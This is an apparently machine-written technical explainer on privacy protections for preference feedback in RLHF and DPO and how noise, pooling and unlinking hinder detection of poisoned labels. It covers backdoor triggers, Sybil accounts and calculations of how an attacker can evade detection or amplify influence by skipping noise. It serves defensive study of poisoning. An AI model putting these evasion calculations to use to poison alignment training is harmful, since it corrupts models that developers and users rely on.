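# Privacy protections for preference feedback and the detection of poisoned alignment training

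## Preference feedback, poisoning and the three privacy protections

Preference feedback is information about which of two or more answers from a language model people judge better. Developers collect it because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or sensible caution, are easier to recognise than to write down as rules. An annotator, meaning anyone whose judgement is used in training, reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. This recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then train the model to produce more answers like those annotators chose.

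Annotators may need protection because their choices can reveal their politics or health. The model may also need protection from annotators, since someone who deliberately submits false labels can change what it learns, an attack called poisoning. These needs conflict because a collector that cannot tell who gave which label also has trouble telling who lied. A collector's ability to find or contain poisoning without learning who contributed what depends on the details of both the training and the privacy protection.

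### From one choice to a trained model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a sensitive prompt. A 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks how well a switch from one drug to another usually goes. Suppose the model offers two answers. One describes the switch as a common strategy and discusses side effects, and the other advises the user to decide with a neurologist. If an annotator prefers the second, the training record contains the prompt, both answers and a one-bit label for the preference.

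One bit means little alone, so developers fit a statistical model to many of them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the chance that answer A beats answer B on prompt x depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Under the model, honest annotators will therefore sometimes disagree, so a label that goes against the majority is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

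In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The annotator's bit therefore affects the language model indirectly, through these scores.

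Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It trains the language model on each record by minimising

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each label acts directly on the language model, which matters for privacy.

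### What the collector knows about the annotator

Collectors of preference labels know different amounts about the people who provide them. A paid annotator has a contract and a bank account, and the employer or contractor usually has many labels from the same person. A user who rates answers inside a chat product may give only a few labels, but the company can connect them to an account and to the whole conversation. On a public voting site, where visitors compare answers from different models, the collector may know no more than a network address and a browser cookie. Particular operators may keep more or less data than this.

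Who writes the prompt also changes. Hired annotators mostly judge answers to other people's prompts or to public text. For these annotators, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, treat the prompt and answers as public and protect only the label. Protecting the label is not enough if the engineer with Parkinson's does the rating, because the prompt contains the diagnosis. Cho and Sun therefore protect the whole record. Both approaches are reasonable for the annotators they were designed for, but a guarantee designed for one group should not be presented as covering the other.

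Hired annotators may also represent other people's preferences poorly. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue for collecting preferences from the public because labellers' preferences differ from real users', but they identify the sensitivity of that data as the obstacle.

### Why labels need protection

People's choices on politically charged prompts can reveal their stance, beliefs or group membership. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list harassment and employment discrimination as possible consequences. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of investment advisers rating model-written recommendations, whose labels may partly reveal their strategies and risk tolerance.

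A thief could steal such labels from the collector's database, and the trained model can also leak them. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the training data. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) built one for preference records. For each answer, they divided its probability under the aligned model by its probability under a reference model, typically the same model before preference training. Training should raise this ratio for the chosen answer and lower it for the rejected one, so a large difference between the two ratios suggests that the record was in the training set. They scored the attack by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing scores 0.5.

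On Stack Exchange questions, with the model Mistral-7B, the attack scored 0.93 against DPO and 0.52 against RLHF. On film reviews, an easier task where the preferred text was the positive one, it scored 0.56 and 0.51. The attacker in these tests already has the full record and a suitable reference model, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to an everyday risk. A successful attack also reveals only that a comparison was in the data, not who made it. The difference between the two training methods fits other evidence. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with a relative of DPO were more likely to regurgitate training data than models trained with RLHF.

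Jiang and colleagues tested a threat closer to what annotators worry about, in which an attacker who knows the prompt and both answers tries to guess the annotator's label. They calculated the attacker's advantage by taking its success rate and subtracting both the success possible with a model that had no preference training and the part explained by what the trained model had learned in general, as measured on unseen pairs. Ordinary DPO left an advantage of 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets. Noise-based protection kept the advantage below one point.

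Feng and colleagues' favorable result for RLHF doesn't cover the reward model, because they attacked only the finished language model. Developers increasingly share reward models across applications and use them to pick the best of several candidate answers. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) argues that each pick leaks a little information about the preference data, and that nothing limits the total leakage over many queries.

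Removing names does not fully protect privacy either. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a model on regional averages of answers to the World Values Survey, a global questionnaire on subjects such as religion and gender equality. The respondents were anonymous, yet an attacker with the model could often tell which region a record came from. This leaks information about groups but would not identify a respondent.

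### Noise

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one contribution can change a result. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a training procedure M with some randomness in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, but M must add more noise. δ is a small allowance for failure, and it can be zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one dataset as under the other, so an observer who starts with even odds about a label can end up at most 73% sure of it. Later processing of the result does not weaken the guarantee, but budgets add up when several procedures use the same data.

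Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest way to provide this protection for a yes/no label. The annotator's device reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, about 73% of reports are true and 27% are flipped; at ε = 0.5, about 62% are true and 38% are flipped. Nobody who sees a single report can be sure of the annotator's real choice. The collector knows the flip rate, so it can recover the overall tendency by scaling up the reports by the noise multiplier, (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

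In this arrangement, called local privacy, the noise is added before the label reaches the collector. Under central privacy, a trusted collector sees the raw labels and adds noise only to what it releases. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the extra error each causes in a simple reward model with d parameters and n labels. It is of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1) under local privacy and shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn) under central privacy. A hundredfold increase in labels therefore cuts the extra error tenfold under local privacy and a hundredfold under central privacy. Central privacy adds much less error, but it requires annotators to trust the collector.

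Label-level privacy protects a single label, while user-level privacy protects everything one person submitted. To provide user-level privacy through randomized response for someone with m labels, the device must randomize each label with a privacy parameter of only ε/m. With ε = 1 and 50 labels, each reported label is correct 50.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Zhang and colleagues derived an error bound for this scheme that grows with the square root of m, so the bound gets worse as each person contributes more labels.

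### Private training methods in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues' alternative works at the level of whole users. In each training step it computes one average gradient per user, the direction in which that person's labels would push the reward model. It then checks that most users' gradients in the batch are close together and removes outliers. Users whose gradients are close to those of at least two thirds of the batch are kept, those close to fewer than half are dropped, and those in between are kept or dropped at random. Because the remaining gradients are similar, a small amount of noise can hide any one of them. On a summarization task with 1,800 users and 50 labels each, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the model it started from in 63% of comparisons at ε = 8. At ε = 3 it won only 39%, so the preference training had made it worse. Even ε = 8 is a weak formal guarantee,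 because it permits a likelihood ratio of nearly 3,000.

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model. They freeze a pretrained network and train a single final layer with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which caps each record's gradient and adds random noise to the batch. The private reward model then picks the best of several answers from a public language model. This step uses no more of the privacy budget because it only processes a result that is already private. The design also avoids training the language model under noise, where gradients have no natural upper limit and the cap distorts them. At ε = 0.5, the private reward model ranked 58.9% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52% to 53% for two rival methods that train the language model under noise. The comparison is slightly inexact because the rival methods had no reward score, so Cho and Sun ranked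 their answers by probability. Raising ε to 2 increased the private reward model's accuracy only to 59.7%, probably because training a single layer limits what it can learn.

Jiang and colleagues noticed that in DPO, the text of a record fixes the line along which a training step moves the model, and the label determines only the step's size and sign. If the true label gives a step of ψ, between 0 and 1, the opposite label would give ψ − 1. Their method, PrivDPO, replaces ψ with ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise with ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), so the average step is still exactly ψ. For example, when the model scores both responses equally (ψ = 0.5) and ε = 1, every step has size 1.08, and about 73% of steps go in the right direction and 27% in the wrong one.

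With a 3-billion-parameter model at ε = 1, PrivDPO ranked 63.6% of held-out pairs correctly, against 64.8% for ordinary DPO and 60.3% for plain label flipping. It also worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters. DP-SGD, which also protects the prompt and answers, reached 55% on the small model even at ε = 16. The trainer in PrivDPO still handles the raw labels, so the guarantee holds only against people who see the trained model or its checkpoints.

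Private preference training has become practical for protecting a single label. At ε = 1, accuracy on public benchmarks can fall by around one percentage point, and the extra computing time is negligible. Protecting a whole person is much harder, and Jiang and colleagues leave it for future work. Qi and colleagues, who also found that adding noise to labels worked better than adding it during training, accept a privacy budget for each person that grows with the number of answers, reasoning that their records carry no identities. A person's privacy then depends on anonymity as well as noise. Noise also gives little protection at their larger budgets. At ε = 9, with four possible answers, randomized response would be expected to change fewer than one of their 1,500 training labels.

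### Pooling

In federated learning, the labels stay with the annotators. A server sends the current model to a sample of participants, called clients. Each client trains the model for a few steps on its own data and returns the changed model. The server averages the returned models and starts another round. Wu and colleagues applied this to preferences by having clients train a selector, a small model that picks the better of two answers. The server then uses the averaged selector to label new answer pairs of its own for DPO. An extended version groups clients with similar preferences, trains one selector per group and labels each pair by a majority vote of the selectors.

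The server in this scheme never receives a label, but it receives every client's model, which can reveal a good deal about the person whose choices trained it. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide the individual models from the server. In a common form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every model parameter; one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the updates are added together, so the server learns only their sum. Because that sum is exact, neither this scheme nor secure aggregation limits what the public can infer from the finished model unless someone also adds differential privacy.

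### Anonymity

The third protection leaves the labels accurate but removes their connection to a person. A collector can delete identifiers such as names, account numbers and network addresses, or replace them with a pseudonym, a stable code that still links all of one annotator's labels. It can also unlink the labels by removing the code and anything else that shows two labels came from the same annotator.

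Anonymity has no numerical measure of privacy like ε. The engineer's prompt contains no name, but age, job, region and a rare diagnosis together may be enough to identify the person. Anonymity also tends to begin only after the server has received the label, since the server generally sees the account or connection behind it. It hides contributors' identities from analysts who work with the stored dataset, and from the public if the collector publishes it.

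| Protection | What the server receives | What an analyst can inspect | Limit on inference from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | Randomized labels | Randomized labels | Set by ε |
| Central noise | Raw labels | Raw labels, if the collector allows it | Set by ε |
| Federated learning | Each client's update | Updates, no labels | None |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The sum | None |
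| Pseudonyms | Raw labels, usually with identity | Raw labels, grouped by code | None |
| Unlinking | Raw labels, usually with identity | Raw labels, ungrouped | None |

Local noise randomizes an annotator's label but does not hide their identity, so a collector may know who sent a label without knowing what that person chose.

### Poisoning

The simplest way to poison preference labels is to pick the worse answer. An attacker may want to lower quality everywhere, or to favour a product or viewpoint on certain prompts. In a backdoor attack, which is narrower still, the attacker picks harmful answers only when the prompt contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. The resulting model behaves normally for everyone who does not use the trigger.

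A lone malicious annotator has one account and can submit only as many labels as the collector accepts from it. A coordinated group of real people can divide the false labels among themselves so that each member's share looks like ordinary disagreement. One person can imitate such a group with Sybil accounts, which are many accounts that pose as different people. These are easiest to create where the collector knows least about its annotators. A second account is hard to get with an employer that checks identity papers, but it may go undetected on a voting site without registration.

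A collector can respond to poisoning by detecting false labels, or the accounts behind them, and removing them. It can also limit the effect of poisoning by designing the training so that no small set of contributions can change the result much, whoever sent them. Ways to do this include capping the number of labels per account and using robust aggregation, such as taking the median of the clients' updates instead of their average.

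Detection usually needs evidence that builds up over one person's labels. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that honest people will sometimes pick the worse answer, so one such pick is weak evidence, but five hundred picks with the same slant are suspicious. Limiting doesn't require names, but it can disadvantage honest people. Zhang and colleagues designed their outlier rule to reduce the amount of noise needed, not to stop attackers, but it would tend to drop a lone poisoner whose labels differ greatly from everyone else's, along with a sincere annotator who has rare tastes. The rule works only if the trainer can group labels by user, which unlinking makes impossible.

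## How noise, pooling and unlinking hide one bad annotator: a worked calculation

To find a bad annotator, a collector can count how often each person disagrees with others, insert questions with known answers, estimate each person's reliability, or look for accounts that agree suspiciously often. These methods all need several labels that the collector can link to one source. Pooling and unlinking remove that link, while noise preserves it but makes each label weaker evidence.

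### How collectors judge annotators

The simplest check is to count how often each annotator disagrees with the majority. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) refines this into a penalty. On every question with mixed answers, an annotator's penalty is 1 divided by the number of people who gave the same answer. If eight people choose A and two choose B, each person who chose A gets a penalty of 1/8 and each who chose B gets 1/2. The annotators with the highest average penalties are the suspects. On five ordinary crowdsourcing datasets, none of them preference data, removing up to ten suspects improved the accuracy of standard ways of combining labels by 9.8% on average.

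Known-answer questions can test an annotator without relying on the majority's answers, but few questions in preference data have a correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives this as a reason older quality checks work poorly on such data. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, looked for questions that do. A useful question must have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the work, so they picked the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of six preference datasets, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

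Liu and colleagues then tested 90 annotators. Those who got every known-answer question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". They recommend using a few tens to a hundred known-answer questions. They also proved that extra questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because an annotator who knows about the test can do just enough work to pass. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can share information to recognise likely checks. Known-answer questions are better at catching carelessness than poisoning, since an attacker targeting one topic can answer everything else honestly.

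Reliability can also be estimated without any known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised the standard method for medical records, where several observers may report different things about a patient and nobody knows the truth. Let C_j(t, k) be the probability that annotator j reports k when the true answer is t, and let π(t) be the overall frequency of t. The method starts from a guess, such as the majority answers, and repeats two steps:

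1. For each question, compute the probability of each possible true answer: P(t | labels) ∝ π(t) · ∏_j C_j(t, j's label).
2. Re-estimate C_j(t, k) as the share of questions with true answer t on which j reported k, weighting each question by its probability from step 1. Update π(t) in the same way.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others, each right 60% of the time, choose B. If A and B are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, even though most of the annotators chose B.

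In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference labels, with "tie" as a third answer. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified annotators, the average reliability score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a low score does not by itself identify a bad annotator.

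### One bad annotator among fifty

The numbers in this example are invented. Fifty annotators label 100 pairs each. The 49 honest ones go against the majority on 25% of pairs because tastes differ. The bad annotator goes against it on 40%, the expected rate for someone who would judge honestly and then reverse 30 labels at random. Assume that enough people label each pair for the collector to know the majority answer.

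With clean, linked labels, the collector expects 25 disagreements from an honest annotator. The standard deviation, a measure of how far such a count typically strays by chance, is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3. The bad annotator's expected count of 40 is 3.5 standard deviations above that, and only about one honest annotator in 1,500 would reach 40 by chance. A cutoff of 40 would still miss the bad annotator nearly half the time, because their count also varies.

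Now let every device apply randomized response at ε = 1 per label, so that 26.9% of labels arrive flipped, real agreements and real disagreements alike. An annotator whose true disagreement rate is q therefore has a reported rate of

0.269 + 0.462q

This gives 38.4 expected disagreements for an honest annotator and 45.4 for the bad one. The gap has shrunk from 15 to 7 while the standard deviation has risen to 4.9, so the bad annotator's expected count is only 1.4 standard deviations above the honest average. About 7% of honest annotators would have a count at least that high by chance.

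More labels can make up for the noise. The gap grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap returns to 3.5 standard deviations with about 590 labels per person. At ε = 0.5, the collector needs about 2,200. If a total budget of ε = 1 has to cover all 100 of a person's labels, the bad annotator stands out by 0.015 standard deviations, which is too small to detect by counting disagreements. More elaborate methods are subject to the same loss of information. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2018) estimates worker quality from the distance between a person's answers and the inferred truth, but those answers already contain noise.

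Suppose instead that the labels have no added noise but the collector sees only one total for all fifty people. It expects 1,250 disagreements among 5,000 labels and finds about 1,265. The standard deviation of the total is 31, so the excess is 0.5 standard deviations, and the collector can't tell from the total who caused it. Even this total gives the collector more information than pooled model updates would, since a sum of updates contains no count of disagreements.

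If the collector unlinks the labels, it still has all 5,000 but can no longer count each person's dissenting labels. A single dissenting label is very weak evidence of a bad annotator, whose labels are only 1.6 times as likely as honest ones to go against the majority. Of the 1,265 dissenting labels, 40 come from the bad annotator, so a dissenting label picked at random has a 3.2% chance of being theirs, against 2% for any label. To remove those 40, the collector would have to discard every dissenting label, including 1,225 honest ones.

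| What the collector has | Expected if all are honest | Expected with the bad annotator | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, linked labels | 25 | 40 | 3.5 |
| Noised, linked labels (ε = 1) | 38.4 | 45.4 | 1.4 |
| Noised, linked labels, but the bad annotator skips the noise | 38.4 | 40 | 0.3 |
| One clean total for fifty people | 1,250 | 1,265 | 0.5 |
| Clean, unlinked labels | No count per person | No count per person | None |

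The third row describes an annotator who tampers with the device so that it sends the false labels without noise. The noise raises everyone else's disagreements to about the attacker's raw count, so skipping it makes the attacker harder to notice. Skipping it also gives each false label extra weight when the collector scales up the reports.

Known-answer questions may catch this attacker. An honest annotator who knows every answer still reports only about 73% correctly and has about a 0.2% chance of reporting 20 out of 20 correctly, so a perfect score is suspicious. The test works only while the labels remain linked, and an attacker who expects it can apply the noise honestly to easy questions and skip it elsewhere.

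Reliability estimates can still have some use when identities are lost. Huang and colleagues also worked with HelpSteer2, a dataset without annotator identifiers, by treating each annotation's position in the record as one person. Training with the resulting scores raised a small model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 35.0% to 36.7%. Such scores can improve the average label, but they cannot identify who submitted a false one, because a position may mix the work of several people.

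### False labels spread over many accounts

An attacker with several accounts can evade the disagreement count even when labels are clean and linked. If the attacker divides the 30 reversed labels among ten accounts that each submit 100 labels, each account has about 26.5 expected disagreements instead of 25, an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. This takes more work, since the attacker must supply 970 honest-looking labels to cover the 30 false ones.

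Dawid and Skene's method can make matters worse. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) explain in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* that it assumes annotators make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. It would therefore treat ten accounts under one person's control as ten independent annotators, and by agreeing with each other they would raise each other's reliability scores. Traganitis and Giannakis instead calculate how often each pair of annotators gives the same answer. They show that these rates follow a simple mathematical pattern among honest annotators, and that annotators who don't fit it form a second group. Someone must still decide which group is honest, either by assuming that it is the larger one or by vouching for one trusted annotator.

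In the invented example, two honest annotators who independently depart from the majority on 25% of pairs each will agree on 62.5% of shared questions, while two accounts that copy each other will agree on all of them. Over 100 shared questions, that difference is 7.7 standard deviations, large enough to stand out even among the half-million pairs that 1,000 accounts can form. If each account adds its own noise at ε = 1, the expected agreements fall to 52.7 for the honest pair and 60.7 for the copies, a difference of only 1.6 standard deviations. Noise weakens this comparison more than it weakens the disagreement count because it changes both accounts' answers.

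Skipping the noise helps a lone attacker hide, but it exposes a group of copied accounts, because their reports agree 100 times out of 100 when the collector expects about 53. A careful group would make its accounts differ on unimportant questions or never have two accounts answer the same question. Even honest collection often leaves little overlap to examine. Huang and colleagues found very few public preference datasets with several labels for each pair. Pooling and unlinking make it impossible to compare accounts.

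When false accounts outnumber honest ones, detection can penalize the honest ones more. Jagabathula and colleagues give an example in which every question gets correct answers from r honest workers and wrong ones from k colluders. Honest workers get a penalty of 1/r and colluders get 1/k, so if k is larger than r, filtering out the workers with the highest penalties removes honest people first. Their alternative penalty resists such collusion better, but they also proved that when honest workers make no errors, k skilled attackers can become indistinguishable from k honest workers. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* gives a method for estimating workers' error rates even when almost half of them collude perfectly.

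Such limits apply to accounts, but the collector needs them to apply to people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. Jagabathula and colleagues point out that payment makes this harder, because each account needs its own bank details or credit card. But AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes social media groups where people try to buy and sell data workers' accounts at AI-training firms. A contract and a bank account may therefore belong to someone other than the person who gives the labels.

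### What the collector can still inspect

A collector that stores prompts and answers can still search that text after adding noise to the labels or unlinking them. Many dissenting labels on prompts about one company or containing one odd phrase would be a reason to look closer. Federated learning usually leaves this text on the annotators' devices.

If several people judge the same pair of answers, the collector can still obtain vote totals under every protection. Unlinking leaves the totals unchanged, the collector can correct them for a known amount of noise, and secure aggregation can add up votes as well as model updates. Suppose 75 of 100 honest voters prefer answer A, and 20 false accounts then vote for B. Support for A falls from 75% to 62.5%. The collector can detect this shift from the total only if it already knows what honest voters think, perhaps from a trusted group, because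 a question that really divides people could produce the same result.

Anyone with access to the finished model can test its behaviour, however the labels were processed. These tests can reveal damage, but not who caused it. They reveal a backdoor only if a tester happens to use its trigger.

### Honest people who look like attackers

The calculation so far has assumed that all honest annotators disagree with the majority at the same rate, but real people's rates differ. If honest rates vary around 25% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the bad annotator's distance from the honest average in the clean case falls from 3.5 standard deviations to 2.3. Extra labels can never raise this figure above 3, because they reduce chance variation but not the real differences between people.

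These differences have ordinary causes. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people, found that education, past experience of toxic content and other traits helped explain systematic disagreement about which prompts are harmful. Jagabathula and colleagues define the true answer to a subjective question as the population's majority opinion. This simplifies the mathematics, but it makes a sincere minority wrong by definition. They also concede that honest but unreliable workers are hard to tell from attackers.

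Filtering annotators by consistency rather than dissent can still change the majority label. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used the *PluriHarms* ratings to compare how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

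The headline figure of 18.6% seems too high for filtering alone. The simulation drew five annotators per prompt. The majority label changed on 17 of 150 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, while the 17 changes alone come to 11%. Some of these changes would probably occur with any random half of the annotators, since close votes change easily.

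Their measure captures inconsistent scoring within a theme, not malice or minority status. It may even penalise careful people, because the prompts range from benign to harmful and someone who judges each on its details could score them very differently. Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate cluster of bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ordinary people are erratic, and one annotator in another dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

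Giving doubtful labels less weight is less drastic than removing annotators, but it also discards disagreement. When Huang and colleagues replaced simple voting with reliability estimates, the share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties, and so dropped from training, rose from 12% to 29%.

Noise makes mistaken removals more common. Suppose 1,000 annotators include ten attackers and fifty honest people with unusual tastes, and members of both groups disagree with the majority 40% of the time. With 100 clean labels each, a rule that removes anyone with at least 40 disagreements would catch about five attackers and remove about 28 honest people, nearly all of them with unusual tastes. With noise added at ε = 1, a cut-off of 46 would catch about the same number of attackers but remove about 25 honest people with unusual tastes and about 70 with ordinary ones.

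## Theory: what added noise does to poisoned preference labels

Skipping the noise helps a bad annotator hide. It also lets a false label move the result further than an honest label does, because the collector scales up every report alike. The size of this advantage takes a few lines of algebra to derive for a simple vote, and theorists have worked it out up to constant factors for a trained model.

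### What a report without noise is worth

Suppose a share q of voters prefer answer A to answer B, and every device applies randomized response, reporting the true choice with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Reports of A come from A's supporters whose choice stayed the same and from B's supporters whose choice flipped. The expected share of reports for A is therefore

s = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

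Solving for q gives the collector's correction:

q = c(ε) · (s − (1 − p)), where c(ε) = 1/(2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

The noise multiplier c(ε) is 2.16 at ε = 1, 4.08 at ε = 0.5 and 20.0 at ε = 0.1. For small ε it is close to 2/ε.

At ε = 1, this correction counts each report of A as 1.58 votes for A and each report of B as −0.58 votes. If an honest voter prefers A, their device reports A 73.1% of the time, so they add an average of 0.731 × 1.58 − 0.269 × 0.58 = 1 vote. If they prefer B, they add an average of 0. An honest voter who switches from B to A therefore adds one vote on average. An attacker who skips the noise can choose which report to send, and switching from B to A adds 2.16 votes. At any ε, this difference is c(ε).

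Suppose 10,000 voters are evenly split, and an attacker controls 100 of them and makes all 100 choose A. If their devices add the required noise, A's estimated share rises by 0.5 percentage points, because about 50 of the 100 would have chosen A anyway. If the 100 send raw votes, without noise, the share of reports for A rises by the same 0.5 points, but the collector then multiplies that rise by c(ε).

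| ε | c(ε) | Shift if 1% of voters lie before the noise | Shift if 1% send raw votes | Standard error, 10,000 voters | Standard error, 1 million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.11 points |
| 0.5 | 4.08 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.20 points |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.5 points | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 1.0 points |

The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error from chance alone. With 10,000 voters, the raw votes shift the result by one standard error at every ε, because the correction magnifies the chance variation and the attack equally. A collector would see nothing unusual in a shift of that size. With a million voters, of whom 10,000 send raw votes, the shift is ten standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. But a real majority for A would explain it equally well, and the collector is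 running the vote to find out whether there is one.

Leaving out the correction would not change the winner, because the corrected share for A passes 50% exactly when the share of reports for A does. The harm occurs before the correction, when the noise weakens the honest votes but not the attacker's.

An attacker needs a smaller share of the voters when submitting raw votes than when lying before noise is added. Suppose honest voters prefer A by 75% to 25% and the attacker wants B to win. If the attacker's voters lie before noise is added, they must make up a third of the total. With raw votes, the attacker needs 19% at ε = 1, 11% at ε = 0.5 and 2.4% at ε = 0.1. The share is much smaller when the privacy budget has to protect a whole person. If a total budget of ε = 1 covers 50 labels from each annotator, each label gets ε = 0.02, the multiplier is 100, and raw votes from about 0.5% of the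 people judging a pair can reverse its result.

### Why better statistics cannot remove the problem

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that every non-interactive local protocol has this weakness when each person holds one yes/no value. In such a protocol, each person sends a single randomized message, and the collector computes its answer from all the messages. The attack picks m of the n participants at random and has each of them report "A".

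In the voting example, the collector can hardly distinguish the attack from a small, honest majority for A. When voters are evenly split and 100 of them send raw votes for A, the number of reports for A averages 5,050, with a standard deviation of 49.7. In an honest population where 51.1% prefer A, the number of reports for A at ε = 1 also averages 5,050, with a standard deviation of 50.0. Because the attacker picked the accounts at random, knowing who reported A doesn't help the collector tell the two cases apart.

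Cheu and colleagues' formal statement compares an evenly split, manipulated population with an honest one that leans toward A. Measure the lean as A's share minus B's, and set it to

c(ε) · (m/n + √(2 ln 6 / n))

Then for any set Y of possible reports, with n at least 931 and m at most n/8,

P(honest reports fall in Y) ≤ 51 · P(manipulated reports fall in Y) + 1/3

In the example, this lean corresponds to 53% support for A at ε = 1 and 79% at ε = 0.1. About a third of the lean comes from the manipulation, and the rest is an allowance for chance. Because of the constants 51 and 1/3, the formal guarantee implies only that any test for telling the two populations apart must be wrong at least 1.3% of the time on one of them. The nearly identical counts better show how little evidence the collector has.

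For yes/no data, an attack on randomized response works against every other ε-private randomizer too, because anyone can reproduce that randomizer's output by applying randomized response at the same ε and then processing the result. Every such protocol therefore makes errors of this size, either without an attack or under one.

In their introduction, Cheu and colleagues give the multiplier as 1/ε instead of c(ε) because they define the noise differently there. Their example device reports the true value with probability (1 + ε)/2, which makes the multiplier exactly 1/ε but gives a privacy budget of about 2ε. When their ε is 0.1, the actual budget is 0.2007, and c(0.2007) is 10, the same as 1/0.1. Their formal theorems use c(ε). Putting a true budget of 0.1 into 1/ε gives 10, which underestimates the attacker's advantage by half.

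The theorem covers only one value per person, so it does not rule out defences that use many linked labels from one account, such as testing whether an annotator's reports on questions with known answers are too accurate to contain noise. It also assumes that participants can send whatever they like, which collectors could prevent by enforcing correct randomization. Cheu and colleagues recommend this where manipulation is a concern. For example, if each device had to prove cryptographically that it had added noise correctly, an attacker could only lie before the noise was added, which has a smaller effect.

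### More options, and rankings

Some feedback forms offer more than two answers, and extra options can give an attacker more power. Cheu and colleagues measured the error in estimated shares by summing the errors across all d options. Attackers who lie before the noise is added can cause an error of about m/n. Attackers who send crafted messages can cause about √d/ε times that error even against the best protocol, and about d/ε times against the simplest extension of randomized response, which uses one noisy bit for each option. Two schemes that are equally accurate in honest use can therefore differ greatly in how much manipulation they permit.

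Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied attackers who want to promote particular items. In the version of randomized response for d items, a device reports the true item with a set probability and otherwise picks one of the others. Suppose a fraction β of all accounts is fake and the attacker is promoting one item with true share f. The largest possible rise in the item's estimated share is

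β(1 − f) + β(d − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

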